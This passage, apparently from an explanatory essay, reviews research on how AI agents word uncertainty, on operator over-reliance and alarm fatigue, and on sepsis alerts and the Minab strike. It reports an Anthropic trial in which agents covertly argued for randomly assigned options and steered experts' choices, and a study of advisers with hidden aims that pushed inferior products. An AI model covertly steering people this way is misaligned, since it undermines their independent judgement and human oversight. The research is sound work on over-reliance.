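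Interpretations also vary by reader and situation, which the averages don't show. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* (2026) cites a review of 20 studies and 52 expressions that found broad agreement on what most words mean, with the notable exception of "possible". That makes "it's possible that this is affecting logins" a particularly poor choice. According to *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025), people read the same expression as a higher probability when the event is common or its consequences are severe. An "unlikely" loss of customer data may therefore sound more probable than an "unlikely" slow page.

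Publishing a scale doesn't solve this if readers don't have it in front of them. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, asked people in 24 countries what probabilities they thought sentences from IPCC reports conveyed. People read the probability terms as closer to 50% than the IPCC intended. Printing the numerical range beside each term brought their readings closer to the official meaning, and the pattern was similar across 17 languages. The study didn't test whether seeing the numbers improves people's decisions.

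The agent can do the same by writing "likely (about 70%)". Numbers are also safer when one agent reports to another. *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?* cites research in which language models translated words like these into numbers much as people do, but a model's own beliefs about the statement distorted the result. An agent that already suspects the network is the cause might read another agent's "unlikely" as a higher probability than was meant.

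### Likelihood and the quality of the evidence

ICD 203 also distinguishes the likelihood of an event from confidence, which is the quality of the sources and reasoning behind the judgement. It bars analysts from putting the two in the same sentence, because a reader could take "we have low confidence that an attack is likely" to mean either that an attack is unlikely or that it is likely but the evidence is thin. AI researchers mostly use "confidence" for the probability of being right, so an agent can avoid a second confusion by writing "quality of the evidence" instead.

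The same probability can rest on strong or weak evidence. Suppose the agent gives a 70% probability that a database fault caused an outage, because such faults caused 7 of 10 similar outages. Ten more cases could move that estimate anywhere from 35% to 85%. If the 70% came from 140 of 200 outages, ten more cases could move it only to between 67% and 71%, so the operator has more reason to run another check in the first case. The quality of the evidence also depends on more than the number of cases, since 200 outages from before a major redesign may be worse evidence than ten from after it.

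Readers may not pay much attention to explanations of uncertainty. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), about 200 people made decisions with AI advice. One group got an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, another got an explanation of its verdict, and a third got no explanation. Their average confidence in their decisions, on a seven-point scale, was 5.78 in the first group, 5.70 in the second and 5.78 in the third. People were more confident when the AI's certainty was high, so they did notice the level, but explaining it made no measurable difference. The groups also didn't differ in how much they said they relied on the AI.

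### First-person hedges

Small changes in wording can greatly change how much people rely on an answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) tested many opening phrases and reports the share of people who relied on the answer after each: 4% for "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% for "I'm pretty sure it's", 84% for "I'm pretty confident it's" and 96% for "I am certain it's". The figures move in steps of four points, which suggests only about 25 responses per phrase, so the exact order of phrases with similar rates means little. Still, an agent that alternates between "pretty sure" and "pretty confident" for style may be sending two different messages.

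Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) ran an early and fairly large test of hedging in *I'm Not Sure, But…*. They asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants saw an answer to each question from a fictional AI search engine, which was right on four questions and wrong on four. One group saw answers without hedges. In two other groups, some answers began with a hedge, which was in the first person for one group ("I'm not sure, but…") and from a general perspective for the other ("It's not clear, but…"). A fourth group had no AI answers and could search the web.

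| Group | Final answer matched the AI's | Final answer was right |
|---|---|---|
| Plain AI answers | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| General hedges | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| First-person hedges | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| No AI answers | 58.4% | 74.2% |

First-person hedges raised people's accuracy by nearly nine percentage points. The smaller gain from general hedges could be due to chance. People without the AI were still the most accurate, but the AI was a poor adviser because it was wrong half the time.

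The experimenters assigned the hedges at random, so the hedges gave no information about which answers were wrong. They still helped, probably because they prompted people to check. In the first-person group, participants said they had used their own web search for 34.1% of hedged answers and 23.0% of unhedged ones. The benefit of a hedge may therefore depend on the reader having time to check and a source to check against, which an operator in the middle of an outage may lack.

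First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again, by about a third of a point on a five-point scale. Microsoft's design guidance *Linguistic uncertainty expressions* recommends phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…" but warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises designers to test them with the system's actual users.

### Length and polish

A longer explanation can make an answer seem more reliable than it is. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to judge how likely a model's answers were to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all now old. Each participant read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, but did not see the model's internal confidence.

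The explanations left out much of the information in the models' own probabilities, which separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the ordinary explanations scored 0.59 to 0.60, not far above guessing.

In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw explanations in three lengths and with three strengths of hedging. For GPT-3.5, long explanations had a median of 115 words, short ones had 34, and bare statements such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]" had about nine. Stronger hedges lowered people's confidence, as intended, but longer explanations raised it. The data fitted a difference between long and short explanations 25 times better than no difference, and the evidence for a difference between short explanations and bare statements was even stronger. The extra words didn't help people tell right answers from wrong ones, with an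 average AUROC of 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 for bare statements.

Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the responses whose hedging matched the model's internal confidence, to simulate a model that words its answers honestly. People's confidence became better calibrated and better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but their final answers on the multiple-choice questions were no more accurate. They could tell when the model was probably wrong, but few knew enough to find a better answer. When people replaced the model's answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model had been right on 39% of those questions. An accurate warning is therefore more useful when the report also names a check that the reader can carry out.

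This result might count against the full outage report, which is much longer than the vague one, but the long explanations in the experiment mostly gave more of the model's reasoning about its answer. A longer list of things the agent hasn't checked might have the opposite effect, though the experiment didn't test this. To shorten a report, it seems reasonable to cut the argument for the leading cause and keep the facts and the list of what hasn't been checked.

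Graphics and fine detail may also make a forecast look too certain. Cambridge Judge Business School's *Why human expertise still matters in the age of AI certainty* (2026) describes a study of two regional planning organisations in the western United States that used the same simulation software to predict the effects of policies 20 years ahead. One showed the public detailed 3D graphics, and people came to treat the simulation as what would actually happen. The other limited the detail and used ordinary charts, and its audience continued to distinguish the model from the real outcome.

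The researchers drew on 110 interviews and over 72 hours of observation, but their evidence is only suggestive because two organisations can differ in many other ways. At the shop, this evidence would favour writing "about 45%" instead of "44.7%", because three similar outages are too few to justify the precision that "44.7%" implies.

### Marking doubt on the whole answer or on its parts

An agent may be sure of one part of a report and unsure of another. A single figure hides this, so more detailed marking seems like an obvious improvement. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested the idea on 192 people in four equal groups. Each person answered eight yes-or-no medical questions with help from an AI that was right on half of them, and could follow links or search the web. All the groups saw the same answers, with uncertainty shown in different ways:

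- **None:** the answer alone.
- **Whole answer:** one bar with a percentage.
- **Reasoning steps:** a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, each with its own percentage.
- **Words:** red shading that was darker where the model had given a word a lower probability.

Shading individual words increased agreement with the AI from 67.4% to 73.0%. The other two displays didn't measurably change agreement, but both made people less confident in their own answers. The diagram of reasoning steps also reduced checking. People who saw it clicked a link on 31.8% of questions and searched the web on 24.7%, compared with 55.7% and 34.2% for people who saw no uncertainty. Accuracy was between 61.7% and 65.7% in all four groups, and the differences could be due to chance.

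The diagram may have made people feel that somebody had already examined the argument. One participant in that group didn't check because the AI seemed to have summarised all the key information. The researchers calculated and drew the uncertainty differently at each level of detail, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the detail from the effect of the display. They defend this as realistic, since each level needs its own method. The model's figures were also often overconfident, so better estimates might have helped more.

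Word-by-word shading can also mislead readers of an outage report, since a word may have a low probability only because the model could have used a synonym. Separate figures for each cause are easier to interpret, but they could discourage checking in the same way as the diagram. This is one reason the agent should use the report to ask somebody to read the time limit, as well as to list its doubts.

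### Hedges in other languages

A shop with staff in several countries may want its agent to report in each person's language, but translating a report may not preserve the doubt it expresses. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, prompted three models from 2024 to express certainty or doubt while answering thousands of multiple-choice questions. In Japanese, 59% of GPT-4o's expressions were weak, such as "I think". Strong expressions were more common in German and Mandarin.

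They then recruited 45 bilingual people for each of French, German and Japanese. Each person saw 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in the other language, with only the opening of an AI's reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. To estimate the danger from strongly worded answers, Rathi and colleagues multiplied two rates:

over-reliance risk = share of strongly worded answers that are wrong × share of strongly worded answers that people rely on

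| GPT-4o | English | French | German | Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly worded answers that were wrong | 11.3% | 16.0% | 15.4% | 14.9% |
| Strongly worded answers that people relied on | 66.3% | 54.5% | 61.9% | 78.9% |
| Over-reliance risk | 7.5% | 8.7% | 9.5% | 11.7% |

The model hedged most in Japanese, but its strongly worded answers also carried the highest risk in that language. The same people relied more on hedged answers in Japanese than in English, perhaps because speakers of Japanese hedge so often that listeners learn less from a hedge. The multiplication assumes that people rely on wrong answers as often as right ones, which is plausible here because they never saw the answers. An operator who can see the whole report may be better at telling wrong answers from right ones. These differences between languages are another reason to keep the percentage when translating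 the sentence around it.

### Whether hedging makes readers more selective

Hedging has an obvious possible drawback. Readers might accept fewer answers of every kind without becoming any better at choosing which to reject. A simple measure of this is selectivity:

selectivity = share of right answers accepted − share of wrong answers accepted

If a hedge lowers readers' acceptance of right answers from 80% to 60% and of wrong answers from 50% to 30%, selectivity, the difference between the two rates, stays at 30 percentage points. Readers accept fewer answers overall but are no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

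Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested this with a puzzle in which a person could see the target pattern and an AI could see the available pieces. The person might ask for "the pink spiral piece" when the AI had two that fitted the description. The AI often repeated the vague description in its reply, so the person couldn't tell which piece it had placed.

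The researchers showed recordings of these exchanges to 210 people, who decided whether to accept each placement. About 36% of the placements were right. One group saw the AI's original messages, and a second saw the same messages with a precise description of the piece. A third saw the description and a hedge on about half of the wrong placements, which researchers who knew the right answers had chosen. A fourth saw the hedge whenever the AI's own estimates were spread widely enough over the possible pieces. A fifth saw the original messages and the AI's board.

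The table compares these results with those from the two experiments on medical questions. The figures for first-person hedges come from Kim and colleagues' exploratory analysis of the group that saw both hedged and unhedged answers.

| Experiment | What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Selectivity, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-person hedges | No hedge on the answer | 92.2% | 56.4% | 36 |
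| | Hedge on the answer | 89.2% | 48.0% | 41 |
| Level of detail | No uncertainty | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31 |
| | Figure for the whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 22 |
| | Figure for each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30 |
| | Shading on each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31 |
| Puzzle | Original message | 79.0% | 78.3% | 1 |
| | Description | 78.6% | 57.1% | 22 |
| | Description and well-aimed hedges | 73.7% | 36.4% | 37 |
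| | Description and the AI's own hedges | 60.1% | 50.2% | 10 |
| | Original message and the AI's board | 64.8% | 30.1% | 35 |

Well-aimed hedges made people much more selective, and these people did about as well as those who could see the board. But hedges based on the AI's own estimates seemed to do more harm than good. With those hedges, selectivity was 10 points, compared with 22 for the description alone, although that difference could be due to chance. The estimates were poor at identifying wrong placements, and some right placements were hedged too. People accepted 49% of those right placements, compared with 87% when they saw the description without a hedge.

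Other research mostly supports the pessimistic view. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 400 people solved logic problems and estimated quantities from images. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words each reduced over-reliance in some conditions, but they generally didn't improve appropriate reliance (accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice). Some participants became more confident after relying on the AI badly.

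*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found a similar pattern when it varied how much detail people saw about an AI's advice. People accepted right advice 67.8% of the time with one display and 77.4% with another, but their acceptance of wrong advice also rose, from 56.2% to 64.6%. Selectivity, the gap between the two rates, barely changed, from about 12 points to 13.

The results from Kim and colleagues are a partial exception. The group that saw first-person hedges was more accurate than the group that saw plain answers, although Poelitz and colleagues cite the experiment as evidence that hedging reduces acceptance without improving accuracy. The hedges were random, so the improvement can't have come from hedging the answers that were more likely to be wrong. Participants could search the web, whereas people judging the puzzle couldn't inspect the piece. But being able to check isn't enough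 by itself, since Villavicencio and colleagues also provided a search tool and found no gain in accuracy.

So hedging can lower acceptance of wrong answers more than right ones. It can help when the hedges are mostly on wrong answers, or when they lead people to check. Many agents have trouble hedging mostly on wrong answers, because their confidence often separates successes from failures only a little better than guessing.

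How much a badly aimed hedge costs depends on how often the agent is right. If a is that share, then:

good decisions = a × share of right answers accepted + (1 − a) × share of wrong answers rejected

In the puzzle, where a was 0.36, the description alone leads to good decisions 56% of the time, and the AI's own hedges lead to them 54% of the time. If the AI were right 90% of the time and people accepted placements at the same rates, the figures would be 75% and 59%. The gap between these two figures overstates the harm from hedging, because people would probably accept more placements from a better AI, and some of those who rejected a right one only wanted to ask a question first. But hedging at random still does more harm when the agent is usually right.

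Describing the action or the evidence precisely is less risky because the agent doesn't need to know when it is wrong. In the puzzle, the description added only about five words to the average message and raised selectivity by about 21 points, while acceptance of right placements barely changed. *AI, Take the Wheel* (Gor, Sung and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a trivia tournament with 23 experienced players and 16 AI agents. When people and AI disagreed, the AI's stated confidence was almost useless for deciding who was right. But explanations that cited specific clues from the question helped people abandon wrong answers 12% more often.

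Specific details can also mislead. The players tended to trust explanations that contained quotations or superficially resembled the question, but other features better predicted a right answer. An agent at the shop can reduce this risk by giving details the operator can verify, such as the log's name and the time of the entry.

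## What operators do with reports: over-reliance and alarm fatigue

Even a well-worded report leaves the decision to the operator. Over-reliance means accepting an agent's output when it is wrong, or when the operator should have used their own judgement. Alarm fatigue means responding less to warnings after most of them prove false or unimportant. The same operator can show both in one evening, ignoring forty warnings and then accepting the next without checking it.

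Companies that put a person in charge of an agent usually assume that the person still makes the important decisions. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) describes this assumed division of work, in which the agent writes code and gives advice while the expert decides what to measure and how to interpret ambiguous evidence. In October 2026, Anthropic published a randomised trial that tested whether experts do make these decisions.

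### Fifty analysts and a coin flip

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates the effects of actions, to analyse data from a fictional farming cooperative. Each worked with Claude Code for about an hour. The cooperative's board wanted to know whether to extend or end its advice service for members. The service had to raise productivity by about 3–4% to be worth keeping, but the board hadn't said how to measure productivity.

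The analysts therefore had to make four choices in which both options were defensible. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option an analyst's agent would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to make the best honest case for that option, without falsifying data, and to stop favouring it if the data clearly contradicted it. Analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about half the time if the agent had no influence. The Chinese outlet 新智元 gives the rate for each choice in *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

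| Choice | Options | Analysts who took the agent's side |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare, or yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weight of each farm | Equal, or greater for larger producers | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Changes over time, or a direct comparison with statistical adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Those enrolled, or the whole membership | 81% |

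The 86% includes analysts who would have chosen the same option anyway. To correct for this, Herdağdelen and colleagues compared how often analysts chose an option when the agent favoured it and when it favoured the alternative. The difference was 72 percentage points, so the coin flip determined about 72% of the choices. Analysts would have made the other 28% whichever option the agent favoured, and half of those matched the agent's side by chance, which gives 72 + 14 = 86%.

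In 38 cases, an analyst had stated a preference before the agent gave its own. Analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed, compared with 6% when it agreed. One analyst had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background and writing a plan, but when the agent argued for changing two parts of it, the analyst told the agent to go ahead with its recommendation.

Afterwards, 52% rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The questionnaire asked why they had chosen one option over the other, and people naturally give an argument they find convincing as their reason, so those who left out the agent were not necessarily concealing its role. Most also remembered their decisions accurately. Still, anyone who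 reads such explanations later can't tell from them whether the analyst thought of the argument or borrowed it. As Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment*, asking people how much they relied on AI doesn't reveal its full influence.

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that neither research experience, education, self-rated expertise nor trust in AI reliably reduced the effect, although a trial of 50 people could easily miss a moderate difference. The analysts' confidence didn't reveal the effect either. On a scale from 0 to 100, those who took the agent's side on all four choices rated their confidence in the recommendation at 71 on average, and the others averaged 73.

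The agent in the trial was told to take sides. Ordinary agents aren't, but they may not be neutral either. Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a German report on the trial, says that an agent without such instructions made the same four choices and the same final recommendation in 91% of runs. The trial also used one task with synthetic data, and the analysts knew the methods but were new to farming. People who run the same shop every day may hold firmer views about it.

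### When neither option is wrong

Researchers usually measure over-reliance by counting how often people accept wrong advice. As Herdağdelen and colleagues note, this requires a right answer, and none of the four choices had one. An analyst who followed the agent's suggestion to measure yield per hectare made no mistake.

Each choice in the trial could move the estimated gain by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold. Following the agent could therefore affect the result, even if it may be a sensible way for a tired analyst to choose between two equally good options. The agent's direct influence on the final recommendation was uncertain. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it opposed extension, a gap that could be due to chance (p = 0.069). Yet in an exploratory analysis, the coin flips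 on the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation.

Whether the analysts relied too much depends on what the board was paying for. It got a competent analysis, but if it wanted an expert's independent judgement, a coin toss determined much of that judgement. That would fit the second half of the definition of over-reliance, which covers decisions that the operator's own judgement should have settled, but somebody has to specify beforehand which decisions those are.

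Independence matters most when several people check the same thing. Suppose three engineers at the shop separately review a plan to move the database, and all three use the same model, which leans towards doing it at once. If each goes along with the model 86% of the time, all three will back the move about 64% of the time (0.86³). If they had no common influence and each was equally likely to back or oppose the move, all three would back it 12.5% of the time. The manager can't tell from three signatures whether the engineers shared an influence. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of such false consensus, including in reviews of AI safety.

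People can find an AI adviser helpful even when it steers them toward a clearly worse option. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and colleagues in which 233 people took advice on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some of the AI advisers had a hidden aim of promoting an inferior option. These advisers multiplied the odds that people would prefer that option by roughly five to eight, but between 76% and 87% of people still called them helpful, depending on the adviser and the kind of decision. So a shop that asks its engineers whether the agent's reports are useful may learn little about whether the reports lead to good decisions.

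### Analysts who worked without the agent

The 11 analysts who worked without the agent did much worse than those who used it. Reviewers who didn't know which analyses had used the agent found serious flaws in method or code in 6 of those 11, compared with 3 of the 50 produced with it. The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 minutes with it.

The difference is too large to be chance, but 新智元 reports that the 11 chose to work without the agent, so they may have differed from the others in skill or effort. With so few people, the true rate of serious flaws among analysts like them could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%. Anthropic also sells the agent, so it has an interest in this half of the result, though hardly any in the other half.

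A smaller study suggests that the benefit depends on how people use an agent. In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Iqbal, 2026), 20 professionals talked aloud while doing a company's data-science hiring test with the same tool. Those who delegated more got further through the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less of the test. Delegation wasn't randomly assigned, so people who struggled with the task may simply have delegated more.

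Both results can be true, because an agent may prevent coding errors that a person would make alone and still leave that person less able to notice when its approach is wrong. This is difficult for operators because the report looks equally polished whether the approach is right or wrong.

### Wrong answers and "I don't know"

During an unfamiliar outage, the most useful thing an operator can say may be "I don't know what is causing this", because it brings in other people and keeps them looking for the cause. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments, with 3,132 people in total, that tested whether AI advice makes people less willing to say this.

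Each person was asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that the AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong. In the first four experiments, people could ask for the model's answer, and in the last one it appeared automatically. In some groups, people earned 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

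| Experiment | People | Declined, no AI | Declined, AI | Declined, no AI, with money | Declined, AI, with money |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 314 | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 310 | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2 | 812 | 17% | 1% | 21% | 2% |
| 3 | 843 | 32% | 2% | 41% | 8% |
| 4 (AI answer shown automatically) | 853 | 35% | 1% | 39% | 7% |

People with access to the AI answered nearly every question but got fewer right. Without money at stake, they were correct on 9.2% of questions, compared with 27.5% for people without the AI. Some must therefore have given up answers they knew or could have worked out. The second experiment also measured confidence, which averaged 75.9 out of 100 with the AI and 29.6 without it.

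Payments made people more careful, mostly about whether to believe the AI. They asked for its answer less often (4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3 in the third experiment), and the share of right answers with AI access rose by 5 to 7 percentage points. They also declined to answer slightly more often in the third and fourth experiments. But in all three experiments with payments, people with the AI remained far less willing to decline than people without it.

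This habit lost people money. An answer was worth giving only if it had more than a 50% chance of being right. In the second experiment, people with the AI got an average of 17% of the paid questions right and 81% wrong, which works out to a loss of about 38 cents over six questions. People without it lost about 8 cents, and someone who declined every question would have lost nothing.

It may have been reasonable for these people to trust the AI. Models often do know about films, and nothing marked these questions as ones that a model would get wrong. The researchers chose questions with bad answers so that the results couldn't be explained as sensible delegation. As they acknowledge, this also means they couldn't show what happens when advice is usually right. An agent that is right about four outages in five might suppress operators' doubt just as much, and usually that would help. The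 harm would be concentrated in the outages it gets wrong, when the operator's doubt would have been most useful.

Marcoccia and colleagues connect their results with research on automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid with too little scrutiny. This bias can lead to errors of commission, such as restarting the database because the agent said so, despite a log showing that the database is healthy. It can also lead to errors of omission, such as missing a failing program because the agent didn't flag it. The researchers cite earlier work in which holding people accountable for accuracy reduced errors of commission, much as the payments did in their own study.

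People also rely on AI too little. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) describes an experiment in which an AI tool read medical images better than two-thirds of the participating radiologists. Giving the radiologists its predictions didn't improve their performance on average, and they often overrode its confident predictions. A general warning to trust agents less would have made their performance worse.

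### Learning to correct an agent's confidence

If an agent always says 90% when it is right 70% of the time, an operator might learn over time to subtract 20 points. Li and Steyvers (2026) tested this in *Learning to Trust* with 200 people. In each of 50 rounds, people watched a brief animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's guess at which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. They judged whether the guess was right, then immediately found out. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only clue.

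| How the AI stated its confidence | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when it was wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People corrected for overconfidence and underconfidence within 50 rounds. Of the people given the reversed scale, 44% never really learned it, compared with less than 15% in the other groups.

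Li and Steyvers describe the learning with two numbers. One, b, is how much a person trusts the AI in general, and the other, w, is how strongly the person responds to its stated confidence. If c is the stated confidence and v is how likely the person thinks the AI is to be right, then:

log(v / (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c / (1 − c))

At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so people treated a stated 60% as about 71%. By the end with the overconfident AI, b had fallen to −1.9 and w had risen to about 2.8, so people treated a stated 60% as about 32%. After each round, b and w change in proportion to the difference between the outcome and v. For example, at the learning rates typical of the overconfident condition, someone who starts out treating "80%" as 83% and sees the AI get that round wrong would treat the next "80%" as about 75%.

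This is encouraging for agents that are consistently overconfident, but the experiment's task was easier than an operator's for a reason unrelated to feedback. The AI's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC above 0.99, calculated from the published distributions. Agents in long tasks have often scored between 0.5 and 0.75. Neither practice by the operator nor statistical recalibration can make up for such poor discrimination.

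Feedback from outages also comes much more slowly. Fifty rounds took about nine minutes, but a company with one serious outage a week would need nearly a year to see 50 cases. By then it might well have replaced the model, and its engineers would have learned to correct for the old one.

Unclear outcomes slow learning further. Suppose that the agent is right 90% of the time when it sounds sure and 50% of the time when it doesn't, but that after 30% of outages the engineers settle on the wrong verdict about its diagnosis. A diagnosis then appears right with a probability of:

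0.7 × (true rate) + 0.3 × (1 − true rate)

The 90% would look like 66% and the 50% would stay at 50%. The gap would shrink from 40 points to 16, and an operator would need roughly nine times as many cases to notice it with the same certainty. Li and Steyvers expect learning to be harder when feedback is late or absent. So in a complex domain, it seems unwise to rely on operators to correct an agent's numbers from experience. The shop could instead record the agent's stated confidence and what engineers later found, and show the operator the success rate next to each new confidence figure.

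### Pilots and changing confidence

McGuirl and Sarter (2006) tested a similar display in *Supporting Trust Calibration and the Effective Use of Decision Aids by Presenting Dynamic System Confidence Information*. Thirty instructor pilots each flew 28 approaches in a flight simulator, using a decision aid for dealing with ice on the aircraft. Half were told only how reliable the aid was overall. The other half also saw the aid's confidence, updated continuously.

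Pilots who saw the aid's changing confidence had significantly fewer stalls caused by ice. They were also more likely to reverse their first response when it didn't work. An overall reliability figure couldn't help them tell when to doubt the aid, because it was the same on every approach.

The second result is more relevant to an operator at the shop. Someone who restarts the database on the agent's advice may keep looking for signs that the restart worked, and a drop in the agent's stated confidence gives them a reason to try something else. But the pilots could feel within seconds whether the aircraft was responding, whereas the operator may need half an hour to find out that a restart didn't help. The stated confidence also has to fall at the right time. The agents in earlier experiments often stayed overconfident until late in a failing task, and a number that stays high could keep an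 operator on the wrong fix for longer.

### Why most flags can be false

An agent that reports every doubt creates a different problem. Suppose that the shop's agent examines 10,000 unusual patterns a day, of which 10 are real faults. It flags 90% of the real faults and only 1% of the harmless patterns. That sounds accurate, but it produces 9 true flags and about 100 false ones:

share of flags that are real = 9 / (9 + 0.01 × 9,990) ≈ 8%

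Harmless patterns outnumber faults by 999 to 1, so even if the agent wrongly flags only a small share of them, false alarms will far outnumber real faults. The table shows the effect of changing the agent.

| Change to the agent | True flags | False flags | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| Catches all 10 faults | 10 | 100 | 9% |
| Wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless patterns | 9 | 10 | 47% |
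| Catches 6 faults, wrongly flags 0.05% | 6 | 5 | 55% |

Catching the last fault hardly changes the operator's day, while cutting false flags by a factor of ten transforms it.

Checking 109 flags at five minutes each would take about nine hours. An operator who skips some of them may be acting reasonably. If a flag has an 8% chance of being real, five minutes of checking is worthwhile only if missing a fault would be worse than losing about an hour of the operator's time. That's true of a fault that stops customers from paying and probably not of one that slows one page slightly, but the operator can't tell them apart without opening the flag.

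Operators may skip even more flags than this. Suppose the operator comes to open about 8% of flags, the same share that turn out to be real. On an average day, they would open 9 of the 109 flags and find fewer than one of the 9 detected faults. The agent alone detects 90% of faults, but the agent and operator together would catch about 7%.

An agent that misses more faults can therefore work better in practice. If the operator has time for only half of the 109 flags and picks them at random, they will find 4.5 faults on average. With the stricter agent in the last row, they can read all 11 flags and find 6. The operator finds more faults with the more sensitive agent only if they read more than two-thirds of its flags.

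An operator who doesn't open a flag also never learns whether it was real, so they may keep a low opinion of the agent even after an update improves it. This is another reason to be wary of needless questions, which agents already ask in large numbers.

### A sepsis alert that missed most cases

Hospitals have long dealt with this problem. Epic, an American maker of hospital records software, supplied hundreds of hospitals with a model that warned of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, or about 7%.

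The model had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it would have raised an alert in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of the sepsis cases. Only 12% of the stays with an alert involved sepsis. The arithmetic is the same as at the shop, with a less rare condition but a much higher rate of false alarms:

(0.33 × 0.07) / (0.33 × 0.07 + 0.17 × 0.93) ≈ 13%

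The published share is slightly lower because these inputs are rounded.

Even a true alert may add nothing. Wong and colleagues found that the model identified 183 patients with sepsis who hadn't received antibiotics in time, which was 7% of the sepsis cases and fewer than 3% of the hospital stays with an alert. In most of the other true alerts, clinicians had already started treatment.

According to the health news site STAT, Epic overhauled the model in 2022 and began advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before using it. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) tested the version from before the overhaul. The model did no better than guessing on predictions made before clinicians had started treating the patient. It seems to have picked up signs, such as test orders, that doctors were already worried.

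An agent at the shop could make the same mistake. If it reads the engineers' chat, it may become more confident that the database is at fault because the engineers are discussing the database. Its report would then look like independent support for what they already believed. To test for this, the shop could score each flag by whether it was true and whether anyone had already noticed the problem.

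### The strike on a school in Minab

Wartime targeting puts people under far more pressure than a hospital or a shop does. During the war between Iran and a US-Israeli coalition that began on 28 February 2026, a strike killed about 120 children at a school in the Iranian city of Minab. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, an AI-enabled targeting system made by Palantir, helped the US military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours.

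What went wrong is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI, according to Newsweek. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time. The Next Web reported in June that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

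The case therefore can't yet count as evidence of over-reliance, but the pace of the strikes raises a question about what a human decision involved. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. If a proper review takes one team an hour, the military would have needed about 42 teams working around the clock. Nobody outside the military knows how many teams it had or how long each review took, and those two numbers would be better evidence of the quality of human control than the fact that a person approved each strike.

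### Asking the operator first

On 77% of the choices in the Anthropic trial, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position. Cornelißen compares this to anchoring, the tendency of a first suggestion to pull later judgements towards it. One remedy is for the agent to ask for the operator's view before giving its own.

The trial gives only modest support for this. Among analysts who had already stated a preference, 60% switched when the agent disagreed. That is less than the 86% for all choices, but the analysts who spoke up early may have been more sure of themselves. It also isn't clear that switching was bad, since the agent may have had a good argument.

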